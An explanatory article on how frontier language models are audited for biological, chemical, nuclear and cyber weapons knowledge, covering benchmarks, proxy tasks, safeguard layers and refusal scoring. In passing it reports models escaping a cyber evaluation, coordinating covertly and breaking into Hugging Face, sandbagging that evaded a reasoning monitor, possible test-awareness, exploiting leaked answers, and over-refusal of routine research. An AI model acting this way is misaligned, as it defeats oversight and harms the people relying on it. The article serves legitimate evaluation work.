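# Auditing AI models for dangerous knowledge, and deciding what to restrict

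## What does an audit of a dangerous subject examine?

Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include virology papers, chemistry textbooks and write-ups of software flaws. A model that can tutor a medical student can therefore also, at least in principle, advise someone who wants to hurt many people. An *audit* is a planned examination of a model and its safeguards in one dangerous subject. The developer or an outside specialist conducts it to inform a decision, usually about whether to release the model, to whom, and with which abilities restricted.

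The subjects are biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and cyberattacks. Each is a *high-risk domain*, a subject in which expert help could enable mass harm.

### Why these subjects

The list of dangerous subjects comes largely from the developers' own safety policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). According to its table, eleven policies cover biological weapons in some form and eleven cover cyberattack or malware, but only six cover nuclear and radiological weapons. Most also cover dangers that aren't tied to a particular subject, such as AI that speeds up AI research, and those need different tests.

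The obvious reason for the choice is how severe the harm could be. Biosecurity specialists interviewed for The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They worry that AI tools could make it easier for another such group to carry out an attack.

That worry makes sense only because few people have the training to make a weapon of this kind, and the shortage has protected everyone else. Under its policy, as METR quotes it, OpenAI therefore looks for models that give "novices", people with a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. But the share of the protection that comes from scarce expertise varies a lot between domains. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think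 tank CSIS, compares them. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, where a model can act directly. A biological weapon still requires materials and laboratory work. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium, precision manufacturing and specialised facilities, none of which a chatbot can supply. Nuclear weapons seem to be on the list more because the outcome would be so bad than because a model is likely to enable an ordinary person to build one. CSIS takes the possibility of AI help more seriously for a state that already has reactors and scientists.

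The last reason is that the same knowledge serves medicine and defence, a overlap known in the field as "dual use". Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's work on AI and biology, describes the hoped-for benefits as faster discovery of therapies, and cures for diseases like cancer and Alzheimer's. The overlap is even closer in computer security, where finding a flaw is the first step to both exploiting and repairing it. CSIS cites a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. Because every restriction on such knowledge also hinders some legitimate users, developers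 need a careful audit rather than a block on the whole subject.

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that scientists have not reached a consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology.

### One request, from classifier to answer

Suppose a pharmacy student asks a chatbot why the flu vaccine changes every year. In a typical product, the question first goes to a classifier, a separate program that sorts text into categories. This one estimates whether a request falls into a forbidden area of biology. The estimate may rise a little because influenza is a pathogen, but the question isn't about making or altering a virus, so the classifier lets it through.

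Most of what the model can say about influenza comes from its first broad training, in which it learned to predict text across a vast collection. All training after that is *post-training*. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples, safety training, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training strengthens the ones that score well. It can also include unlearning, an attempt to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model released that September, says reinforcement learning taught OpenAI's models to reason at length before they answer and to follow the company's safety rules.

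Post-training also taught the model to refuse certain requests, but the student's question doesn't trigger a refusal. The model explains that flu vaccines have to be updated because the viruses keep mutating. A second classifier may check the answer before the student sees it. If the student had asked for help making a flu strain spread more easily, the first classifier should have blocked the request. If it hadn't, the model should have refused.

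The trained refusal is a *model-level safeguard*. It is part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is present wherever the model runs. The classifiers are *system-level safeguards*, controls outside the model that the company can tighten, loosen or switch off without retraining. The two are not completely separate. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, so what the model refuses depends partly on a signal about the user.

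A finding from late 2026 shows why examiners test a model's own refusals separately from its classifiers. SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates models for biological risk, reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) on a test that asks a model to help get round the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. With all production safeguards running, GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor model, refused every request. With the biological classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1%, where earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. The classifiers therefore accounted for nearly all the refusals, and a test of only the complete product would have missed this. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without classifiers. The model's own refusals matter because jailbreaks (prompts that trick a system out of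 refusing) can sometimes get past classifiers, and because companies switch some classifiers off for customers they trust.

### Knowledge, capability and risk

An audit has to distinguish what a model knows, what it can do, and how dangerous it is. People often confuse the three, but a model can score very high on knowledge and still pose little danger.

*Knowledge* is what the model states correctly when an examiner questions it. SecureBio measures it with sets of difficult questions about biology research and laboratory practice. On one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the questions it answered, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. This result does not show whether the model could carry out a project from beginning to end.

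*Capability* is what the model can get done, usually over many steps and with tools such as a code environment or a database. The clearest recent example is a cyber test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built without planting any route for the attacker. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur notes that a model can know about computer security and still struggle to make a series of decisions on its own. The AISI researchers watched both Astra models form hypotheses, test them and adapt to anything unfamiliar. However, a setup error started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended.

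Biology has similar tests. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with a background in biodefence, describes one in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The firm Sequitur Research had the model modify the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms in simulation and design checks on its own first findings. Scores on knowledge and on practical tasks may not rise and fall together. The model scored about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the virology questions, but three points lower on the DNA-screening task. For that task, SecureBio compared test copies of the models that had neither kind of safeguard. Differences that small don't mean much individually, but they are a reason not to infer one score from the other.

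*Risk* is the likelihood and severity of actual harm, given the safeguards, the users and the outside world. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the models in the Zero Energy test ran without the guardrails of the public versions. A real attacker would have to deal with those guardrails, gain a first foothold in the network, and avoid or outpace the people defending it. The result is still not reassuring, and AISI thinks the models can do more than the test showed.

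To explain how a model's capability turns into risk, CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate of some height, and an actor's money, skills, equipment and contacts to a partly built ladder. AI adds rungs, but the actor gets over the gate only if those are the rungs they lack and the ladder is then tall enough. Advice on a difficult laboratory step may do little for a novice who has no laboratory, but may greatly help a trained group that has been stuck on that step. The same model, with the same scores, therefore poses different levels of risk depending on who uses it.

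The people who build the tests know about the gap between their measurements and real-world risk. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *SecureBio AI* that the group's main aim in 2025 was to move beyond asking whether a model knows biology and examine whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Turner devoted much of a preprint, which he introduces in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), to how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Examiners can narrow the gap in cyber by building more realistic networks. In biology, Guerra told The Irish Times, nobody can test the whole path because that would mean testing a person actually building a bioweapon. Examiners therefore always have to infer biological risk from partial evidence.

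### What counts as deployed

Safeguards and users both change, so an examiner has to say which version of a product the findings describe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a system as deployed once a company makes it available for direct, economically relevant use by people inside or outside the company. A release candidate, the version a company proposes to launch, may therefore be deployed well before the public sees it. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) and restricted its use for a period before letting its own staff use it widely as a coding agent.

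Developers also change candidate models while auditors are testing them. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated configurations on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The preliminary findings alone would have described a variant that OpenAI later replaced.

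Safeguards keep changing after launch. SecureBio's BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts, has three tiers: topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, risky topics that verified researchers should be able to access, and benign or borderline biology that should be open to everyone. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports results from running the set repeatedly on products in use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign and borderline prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing almost all the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, refused 88.5% of the hazardous prompts in early October and about 80% a month later. SecureBio attributes both changes to system-level blocks. A safety document from launch day would not show either change. Because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks,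 Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they are valid.

A new version of a model raises the question of how much to examine again. When OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science research, on additional biology data, it reassessed the biological and chemical domain but carried over GPT-5.5's assessment for AI self-improvement, reasoning that the new data was unrelated. The next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, involved no new training. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The two products still pose different risks. On one set of questions about biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% and Rosalind 9.4%. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models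 under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations have mostly examined the standard public product and have covered versions for approved users less consistently.

### Benchmarks, company inspections and the path to a restriction

A general benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and a higher score is better. An audit may use the same questions, but the examiner has to work out from them several things that a leaderboard doesn't show. CSIS lists these as the harmful outcome; the actor and what that actor already has; the bottleneck that the model weakens; the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; the obstacles that remain; and whether defenders gain from the same ability.

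An inspection of company procedures covers matters such as protection against theft, internal use of models, and how managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing only the models invites wrong conclusions about the company as a whole. The events of July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a cyber evaluation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, support their argument. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI had discovered earlier unauthorised coordination among its models, patched the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, and the models rebuilt their communication channel within days. A test of hacking skill measures whether a model could carry out such a break-in, but it would not reveal the company's decision to resume training. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "audit" for work by outsiders with deep access to a company's non-public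 information, and would call much of what developers publish about their own models "evaluation". The broader use of "audit" is somewhat justified, because both kinds of work inform the same release decisions.

An audit starts with a threat, meaning a particular kind of actor and a particular harm, such as OpenAI's example of a novice with a known biological agent. Examiners build tests around that threat, and someone then judges whether the results show that the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer defined beforehand. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry and its "Critical" threshold in cyber, according to the system-card text that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A judgement like that leads to restrictions, in the form of refusals and classifiers. Vaccine researchers need some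 of what the public product withholds, so companies use controlled access, which is release to approved users under conditions and monitoring. When the model changes, the examination starts again. With GPT-6.2 this happened even before launch, when OpenAI found that its new models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted their refusals for high-risk requests.

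## How are the tests for a dangerous subject built?

Test designers first choose an attacker and a harm. They then work out which skills that attacker probably lacks and write harmless tasks that require those skills. OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra are a good example because OpenAI documented each step.

### The attacker and the missing skill

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns a novice who wants to create a known severe threat. Its Critical threshold concerns an expert who wants to develop a new and highly dangerous one, and also covers a model that could complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. OpenAI thinks a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, particularly troubleshooting and *tacit knowledge*, which practitioners learn by doing and rarely write down. An expert already has that skill, so for the Critical threshold OpenAI looks at creative ideas and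 the design of new pathogens.

OpenAI describes both of these as hypotheses. If novices get stuck somewhere else, even a carefully written troubleshooting test will measure the wrong thing.

The focus on novices is common across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies building the most capable models, describes an emerging consensus that a model crosses a critical line when its knowledge, troubleshooting or instructions meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time a low-skill attacker needs. The Forum adds that information may not be enough without a laboratory and dangerous materials, and a written test can't measure access to either.

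Designers mostly ask working scientists which steps require scarce expertise. SecureBio had panels of experts choose the laboratory methods for its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the viruses for its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. OpenAI worked with the firm Gryphon Scientific on questions that span all five stages of creating a biological threat, concentrating on points where a lack of hands-on experience would hold someone up. Some of the answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure, and an outsider could find others only by tracking down the researchers who wrote the relevant papers.

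Chemistry gets much less attention than biology. OpenAI prioritises biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the combined "biological and chemical" category. GPT-6 Astra's High rating in that category is therefore based on biology tests. This seems like a gap, since skill at troubleshooting a virology experiment doesn't obviously imply skill at making a toxic chemical.

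### Safe stand-ins

A *proxy task* is a harmless task that requires roughly the same skill as a harmful one. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

Proxies for the Critical threshold are harder to find, because the skill being tested is designing something that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI chose tasks in which a model predicts the results of real but unpublished experiments. In one, the model receives laboratory measurements for about half of 411 variants of SHP2, a well-studied human protein, and predicts how the rest behave. SHP2 is not a threat, but someone who could predict how a small change to a protein alters its function would need less trial and error to design a more dangerous pathogen. Another task uses viruses that infect only bacteria. A third uses measurements of how coronavirus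 proteins enter cells, which academics had taken using viruses that could not reproduce.

The safer a proxy is, the more evaluators usually have to infer about the actual danger. OpenAI acknowledges that the cell-entry experiment is less relevant to the threat than the design problem it represents, because the academics measured existing proteins and introduced no new mutations. OpenAI also argues that a model that does badly on the SHP2 task probably has limited Critical capability, since the task is more constrained than open-ended design. A model that does well might still fail at the harder problem.

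Cyber examiners need proxies less, because they can let a model attack real software on isolated machines. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra this way on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel.

### The Virology Capabilities Test and its expert baseline

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions. OpenAI says virologists who had or were pursuing a PhD wrote and peer-reviewed the questions. Each question presents a detailed laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one.

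This scoring makes the test much harder than an ordinary quiz. Random guessing gets a standard four-option question right one time in four. It gets every statement right one time in 16 on a question with four true-or-false statements, and about one time in a thousand on a question with ten.

SecureBio then gave questions to 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. (SecureBio's more recent charts show an expert baseline of 21.6%.) The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds this to 31%, treats it as an estimate of an 80th-percentile virologist's score, and uses it as its *indicative threshold*, a score that counts as evidence, but not proof, that a model has reached a capability threshold.

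OpenAI uses three other tests for the High threshold. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results on all four. In the last column, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper estimate.

| Test | Format | Human baseline | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions, select all true statements | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
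| Gryphon tacit-knowledge set | 60 questions, four options each | experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions | 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions | 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four tests, so OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution. OpenAI also thinks the Gryphon set and TroubleshootingBench may be close to *saturated*, meaning that models do so well on them that little can be learned from the scores, and it may retire both. That would leave the virology test, which GPT-6 Astra passes easily, and ProtocolQA, which it fails.

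The human baselines are reported to more decimal places than the data justify. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of the best two or three. SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of a test's questions. On its World Class Bio test, the only expert who outscored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions.

The thresholds for the Critical tests rest on even less evidence, because OpenAI didn't have a panel of people take those tests. For three of the four, it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls the thresholds preliminary. GPT-6 Astra fell short on all four. On the SHP2 task it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. With a gap that large, a somewhat different threshold wouldn't have changed the result, but a future model that scored 0.58 would be much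 harder to judge.

### Question sets, agents and conversations

Multiple-choice tests take little effort to run and don't depend on a grader's judgement. An early example in this field was WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of questions about dangerous knowledge. GPT-6 Astra gets 84.8% on it, so the test can show little difference between strong models. A model may also recognise a correct option that it couldn't have produced unaided. OpenAI used WMDP to study *sandbagging*, where a model performs below its ability on a test, and not to judge GPT-6 Astra's biological capability.

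VCT was harder, as intended, but models caught up quickly. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes how GPT-4o matched the median virologist on it, and how models later reached or passed expert level on several biology tests within two years. By April 2026, the pre-release GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken VCT. Once a model beats all the experts, the expert baseline can't show how much further the model has improved.

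Designers can make a test harder by removing its multiple-choice options. OpenAI did this with ProtocolQA, a test written by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question introduces a glaring error into a common published procedure, describes the failed result, and asks for a fix. World Class Bio goes further, with 96 open-ended questions on biology that only a handful of specialists know. Graders check each answer against a list of points it must include and a list of points it must not. Without the second list, a model could score well by including as many points as possible.

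Examiners use *agent tasks* to test whether a model can carry out a whole project. The model plans, runs software, looks at the results and tries again. One reason to focus on these tasks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), is that agents may increasingly combine several specialised biology tools across an entire workflow, from planning to laboratory automation. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, for example, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool using only the scientific papers, and its score is the share of the original tool's performance that it recovers.

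Agent tasks also reveal failures that question sets miss. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes submitted code with simple mistakes such as bad indentation. Such mistakes offer an auditor little reassurance, since the next version may not make them. GPT-5.5 also refused so many of the tasks in ABLE, a protein-design exercise, that SecureBio had few usable runs to draw conclusions from.

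Finally, experts can talk to the model. Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours talking to two versions of GPT-5.5. In one exchange, given a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real but unpublished follow-up study. The model tended to give high-level direction and withhold practical detail. SecureBio thought this probably limited the help to a novice, but might still assist an experienced person who mainly needed to know where to look. A test score would not have shown this difference. However, conversations are hard to repeat or compare. SecureBio struggled to compare GPT-5.5 with its predecessor because the two had different guardrails.

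### Leaked answers

A test is *contaminated* if the model saw the answers, or something close to them, during training. The score then partly measures memory. OpenAI found a clear case in ExploitBench, a cyber test where a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. On one task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw the examiners gave it, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

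GPT-6 Astra scored 100% overall on the test, but OpenAI thinks this may be inflated because the model may have memorized some of the flaws from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version that used only flaws disclosed after that data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory can't account for the whole difference between them.

In biology, the usual defence is to keep the questions secret. OpenAI and Gryphon never published their question set. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out procedures they had used in their own laboratories, and they had to significantly change several steps of any procedure adapted from a publication. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes World Class Bio and the molecular biology and human pathogen tests as non-public. Secrecy also means that outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good.

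SecureBio has updated the better-known test, VCT, to make it harder to pass with shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the new version, VCT-v2. If VCT-v2 does block the shortcuts, they added almost nothing to Astra's score on the original.

Answers can also leak from the test environment. In one OpenAI task, a model examined five candidate proteins to find those that bind to a target. OpenAI deliberately didn't tell the model that only one did, but some interim versions inferred this from the name of a software setting, which included the words "single_true". OpenAI noticed the problem by reading transcripts and could not have found it from the scores alone. The leak was one of the reasons OpenAI retired the test.

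### What the tests found for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work done through a computer terminal, and set a new high on another test that involves interpreting biological data. One might expect a similar jump on the tests of dangerous biology.

SecureBio found mixed changes rather than a distinct step up. On both versions of the virology test, the model was right on about 61% of the questions it answered, far above the expert baseline but only about three points above GPT-6 Astra. It improved modestly on the human pathogen test but did worse on molecular biology and World Class Bio. On ReproBAIT, a *safeguard-free variant* (a test version without trained refusals or classifiers for biology) recovered between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published tools' performance,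 beating the published tool on at least one task. On the DNA-screening task, the equivalent variant scored 69.8%, down from 72.8%.

Sequitur Research, by contrast, found large improvements on its simulated DNA-modification project, according to thezvi, a commentator who went through the system card. OpenAI, as quoted by Turner, says the work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, and nobody steered it once a run had started.

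OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for biological threats out of a model variant that had no safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge looking for a dangerous idea to pursue. They judged the model weak at this, as it struggled to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel scenarios.

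### Weighing results that disagree

An auditor should check whether these results conflict, because the tests measured different abilities. Sequitur measured whether a model could execute a long project, in a simulation that assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility. The two experts measured whether it could come up with a new threat from a vague prompt. SecureBio's knowledge tests measured whether it could answer difficult questions. A model could plausibly get much better at executing a plan while staying poor at inventing one, and its factual knowledge might barely change. If that happened, a trained group that already has a laboratory and a plan is a greater concern than a novice searching for ideas.

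SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared an underlying model and differed only in their safeguards, and their virology scores ranged from about 59% to 62%. A three-point gain over GPT-6 Astra is about as large as that range, so it may not be a real improvement. Sequitur's result is harder to dismiss as noise, but it also has no indicative threshold, so nobody has said what level of performance would be worrying.

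Successes and failures shouldn't count equally either, because a model that completes a difficult task has shown that it can, while one that fails may only have lacked the right tools or instructions. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts, more time or further training might bring out more. The two experts deliberately used minimal prompts, so their finding is weak evidence of what a specialist could get from the same model through persistent questioning.

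thezvi prefers another explanation, which is that the model sensed that it was being evaluated and held back. There is some support for this. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising tests. And when OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP and hide the fact, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, against nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. But that experiment shows that the model can sandbag when someone instructs it to, not that it does so unprompted. Sandbagging would also have to be quite selective to explain a drop on World Class Bio alongside a gain in virology and a large improvement in Sequitur's laboratory. Ordinary variation between versions seems at least as likely, though OpenAI's experiment also suggests that examiners would struggle to rule sandbagging out.

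The disagreement didn't matter much for the decision, because OpenAI kept the model at High in biology and none of the outside results clearly supported a Critical rating. It would have mattered a lot if the model had been close to a threshold.

### How one setting changes a score

OpenAI originally reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% on World Class Bio in SecureBio's assessment. On 30 October 2026, nearly two months after the model's release, OpenAI corrected the figure to 59.2%. Infobae reports that GPT-6 Astra had web search switched on during the test, while the models it was compared with did not.

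A difference of 2.4 points equals two or three of the test's 96 questions, and it didn't affect any decision about the model. But it did change the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 67.6%, so the newer model's apparent decline grew from 6 points to more than 8. The original score of 61.6% could still be the better guide to what someone misusing the model would get, since that person might well have web search. But it wasn't comparable with the scores of models tested without web search.

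A model's score on the same test can differ between reports by more than the stated margin of error. In April 2026, SecureBio scored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on World Class Bio, with a margin of error of 0.6 points. A few months later, its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* put GPT-5.6 Sol at 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for the older model. A different version of GPT-5.5, different tools or different treatment of refusals could each explain the gap of about six points between the two GPT-5.5 scores. The margin of error covers only the variation between repeated runs of one set-up.

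In cyber, the setup error in the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test similarly gave both Astra models a head start. Before comparing two scores, an auditor should check the model version, the tools and the scoring rule behind each, and should distrust any conclusion that depends on a gap of a few points.

### Why nuclear tests are different

The biology tests are possible because virologists can legally write down what they know and compare answers. Much of the equivalent knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified. In the United States, information about how to design a nuclear weapon can be classified even if a private citizen works it out independently.

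A company can write questions from open textbooks on nuclear physics, but these mostly test what any physics student can learn. For questions about the steps where expertise is scarce, the company's staff may not know the right answers, and the people who do know can't tell them. A correct answer from the model may be classified, so the transcripts need protection too. A government therefore has to supply the examiners, the answer key and the secure computers. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's warheads, to assess its models.

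Under an arrangement like this, the company may learn little more than a general verdict, and the public learns less. Outside researchers can't examine the questions, the expert baseline or the threshold, so they have no way to find an error like the one in World Class Bio. Some developers don't report on the subject at all. OpenAI's overall assessment of GPT-6 Astra, for example, covered biology and chemistry, cyber and AI self-improvement, but had no nuclear category.

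The most sensitive biology tests are starting to look similar. The two experts who tested GPT-6.2 Astra for new threat ideas worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI published only their overall verdict, saying that specific findings could draw attention to harmful ideas. That is a sensible precaution, but everyone else has to take the finding of weakness on trust.

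## Which version of the model is tested, and what do refusals hide?

The two pandemic experts who looked for threat ideas worked with a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra that no customer can use. A test result reflects a model's weights together with the safeguards, instructions and tools used in the test, so the same weights can get a very different score if an examiner changes any of those.

### Three versions of one model

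SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in three configurations: with full production safeguards, with only the biological classifiers switched off, and with no safeguards, a variant that OpenAI and SecureBio call "railfree". All three used the same *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights.

Testing the production version shows what an ordinary user gets, including how much harmless work the safeguards block. It's a poor way to measure what the model knows, because a classifier may stop a request before the model answers. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found that the API (the interface other software uses to reach the model) blocked 40% of the routine research tasks meant for GPT-5.5. In most of the set-ups it tested, the API blocked more tasks than the model refused.

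Testing a model with its classifiers off shows what protection remains if that layer fails. OpenAI runs its own jailbreak tests this way. In one test, an automated attacker gets several attempts and adapts to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Some customers use a product close to this version. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company does not block unsafe answers in real time for this life-science model, and relies mainly on controlling who may use it.

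The variant without safeguards comes closest to showing the most the model can do. Customers don't get it, but examiners need it to find out what the safeguards withhold and what someone could obtain by defeating all of them. This approach goes back to GPT-4, when OpenAI gave expert participants in the study *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* a research-only version that answered biologically risky questions directly.

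Comparing the versions shows how much each layer contributes, which is how SecureBio discovered the missing refusals on its DNA-screening task. On the same task, SecureBio found that the early variant sometimes replaced the high-risk DNA sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion, which a refusal rate doesn't capture. The swap reduces the immediate danger, but a user could apply the same advice to the original sequence.

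### Three ways to score a refusal

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, one attempt each. It gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and refuses 30. An examiner can score this in three ways.

| Treatment of refusals | Formula | Score | Assumed accuracy on the refused questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | right ÷ all questions | 60.0% | zero |
| Leave out | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 85.7% | the same as on the answered questions |
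| Count as correct | (right + refused) ÷ all questions | 90.0% | perfect |

All three scores come from one formula. If *r* is the share of questions refused, *a* the accuracy on the questions answered and *x* the accuracy the model would have had on the refused ones, the score is (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *x*. The examiner knows *r* and *a* but has to guess *x*. Setting *x* to 0, to *a* or to 1 gives the three rows of the table. The highest and lowest scores differ by the refusal rate, so the choice of *x* matters little if the model refuses 2% of the test but a lot if it refuses 30%.

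Counting refusals as wrong answers is correct for measuring how much help a user gets from the tested version, but misleading for measuring knowledge, because it treats a model that refuses to answer as one that can't.

SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score. This is reasonable if the model refuses roughly at random, but safety training makes models refuse dangerous questions in particular. If those questions also need the rarest expertise, the model would probably have done worse on them than on the rest, making the score too high. If they cover well-known dangerous facts, the score could be too low.

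OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which can't underestimate the knowledge behind an outright refusal but can make a model look more capable just because it refuses more. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, attributes the few large gains in GPT-6 Astra's biology results to this adjustment. It also quotes OpenAI as saying that it identifies refusals with probes, which are detectors usually trained on a model's internal activity. Such probes could miss an answer that is merely vague, or one that solves a safer problem without saying so, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with the DNA sequences.

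### The same weights with two scores

OpenAI accidentally provided a good check on these methods when it released GPT-Rosalind-6, the version of GPT-6 Astra for approved organisations. It has the same weights as Astra but refuses less.

Both models took the 60-question biorisk knowledge test that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific. Infobae reports the results from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Each model attempted every question 32 times, and its score depends on its most common answer to each. The question counts and the last row below are calculated from the published percentages.

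| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Right, by most common answer | 63.3% (38 of 60) | 78.3% (47 of 60) |
| With refusals counted as correct | 90.0% (54 of 60) | 85.0% (51 of 60) |
| Simple sum of the first two rows | 92.5% | 87.7% |

With one attempt per question, the third row would equal the simple sum. It is two to three points lower for both models, probably because the scores are calculated per question and the refusal rates per attempt. Every score in the second and third rows corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 60. The refusal rates don't, since 9.4% of 60 is 5.6 questions, but they could be shares of the 1,920 attempts. This is an inference from the figures, and it would explain the gap because a refused attempt changes the score only if it changes the most common answer to a question.

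When a question is scored by the model's most common answer, counting refusals as correct can change the score by less or more than the refusal rate. If the model answers a question correctly in 22 attempts and refuses in 10, the refusals raise the refusal rate, but the question is scored as right either way. If it gives 10 correct answers, 15 identical wrong answers and 7 refusals, the most common answer is wrong. Counting the refusals as correct brings the correct total to 17, so 7 refused attempts change the whole question from wrong to right.

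The examiner also has to decide how to count refusals in the vote. Suppose a model refuses a question 14 times, gets it right 12 times and gets it wrong 6 times. If refusals count as answers, "refused" is the most common answer and the model gets no credit. If the examiner drops refusals before counting the votes, the correct answer wins 12 to 6. An audit report has to state this rule as well as the number of attempts, or outsiders can't reproduce the score.

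OpenAI's indicative threshold for this test is 80%, or 48 questions. GPT-Rosalind-6 got 47, one short, and whether it passed depended on the four questions that the adjustment added. This made no difference to the rating, since the model passed three of OpenAI's four High-level tests with refusals counted as correct, and OpenAI kept it at High.

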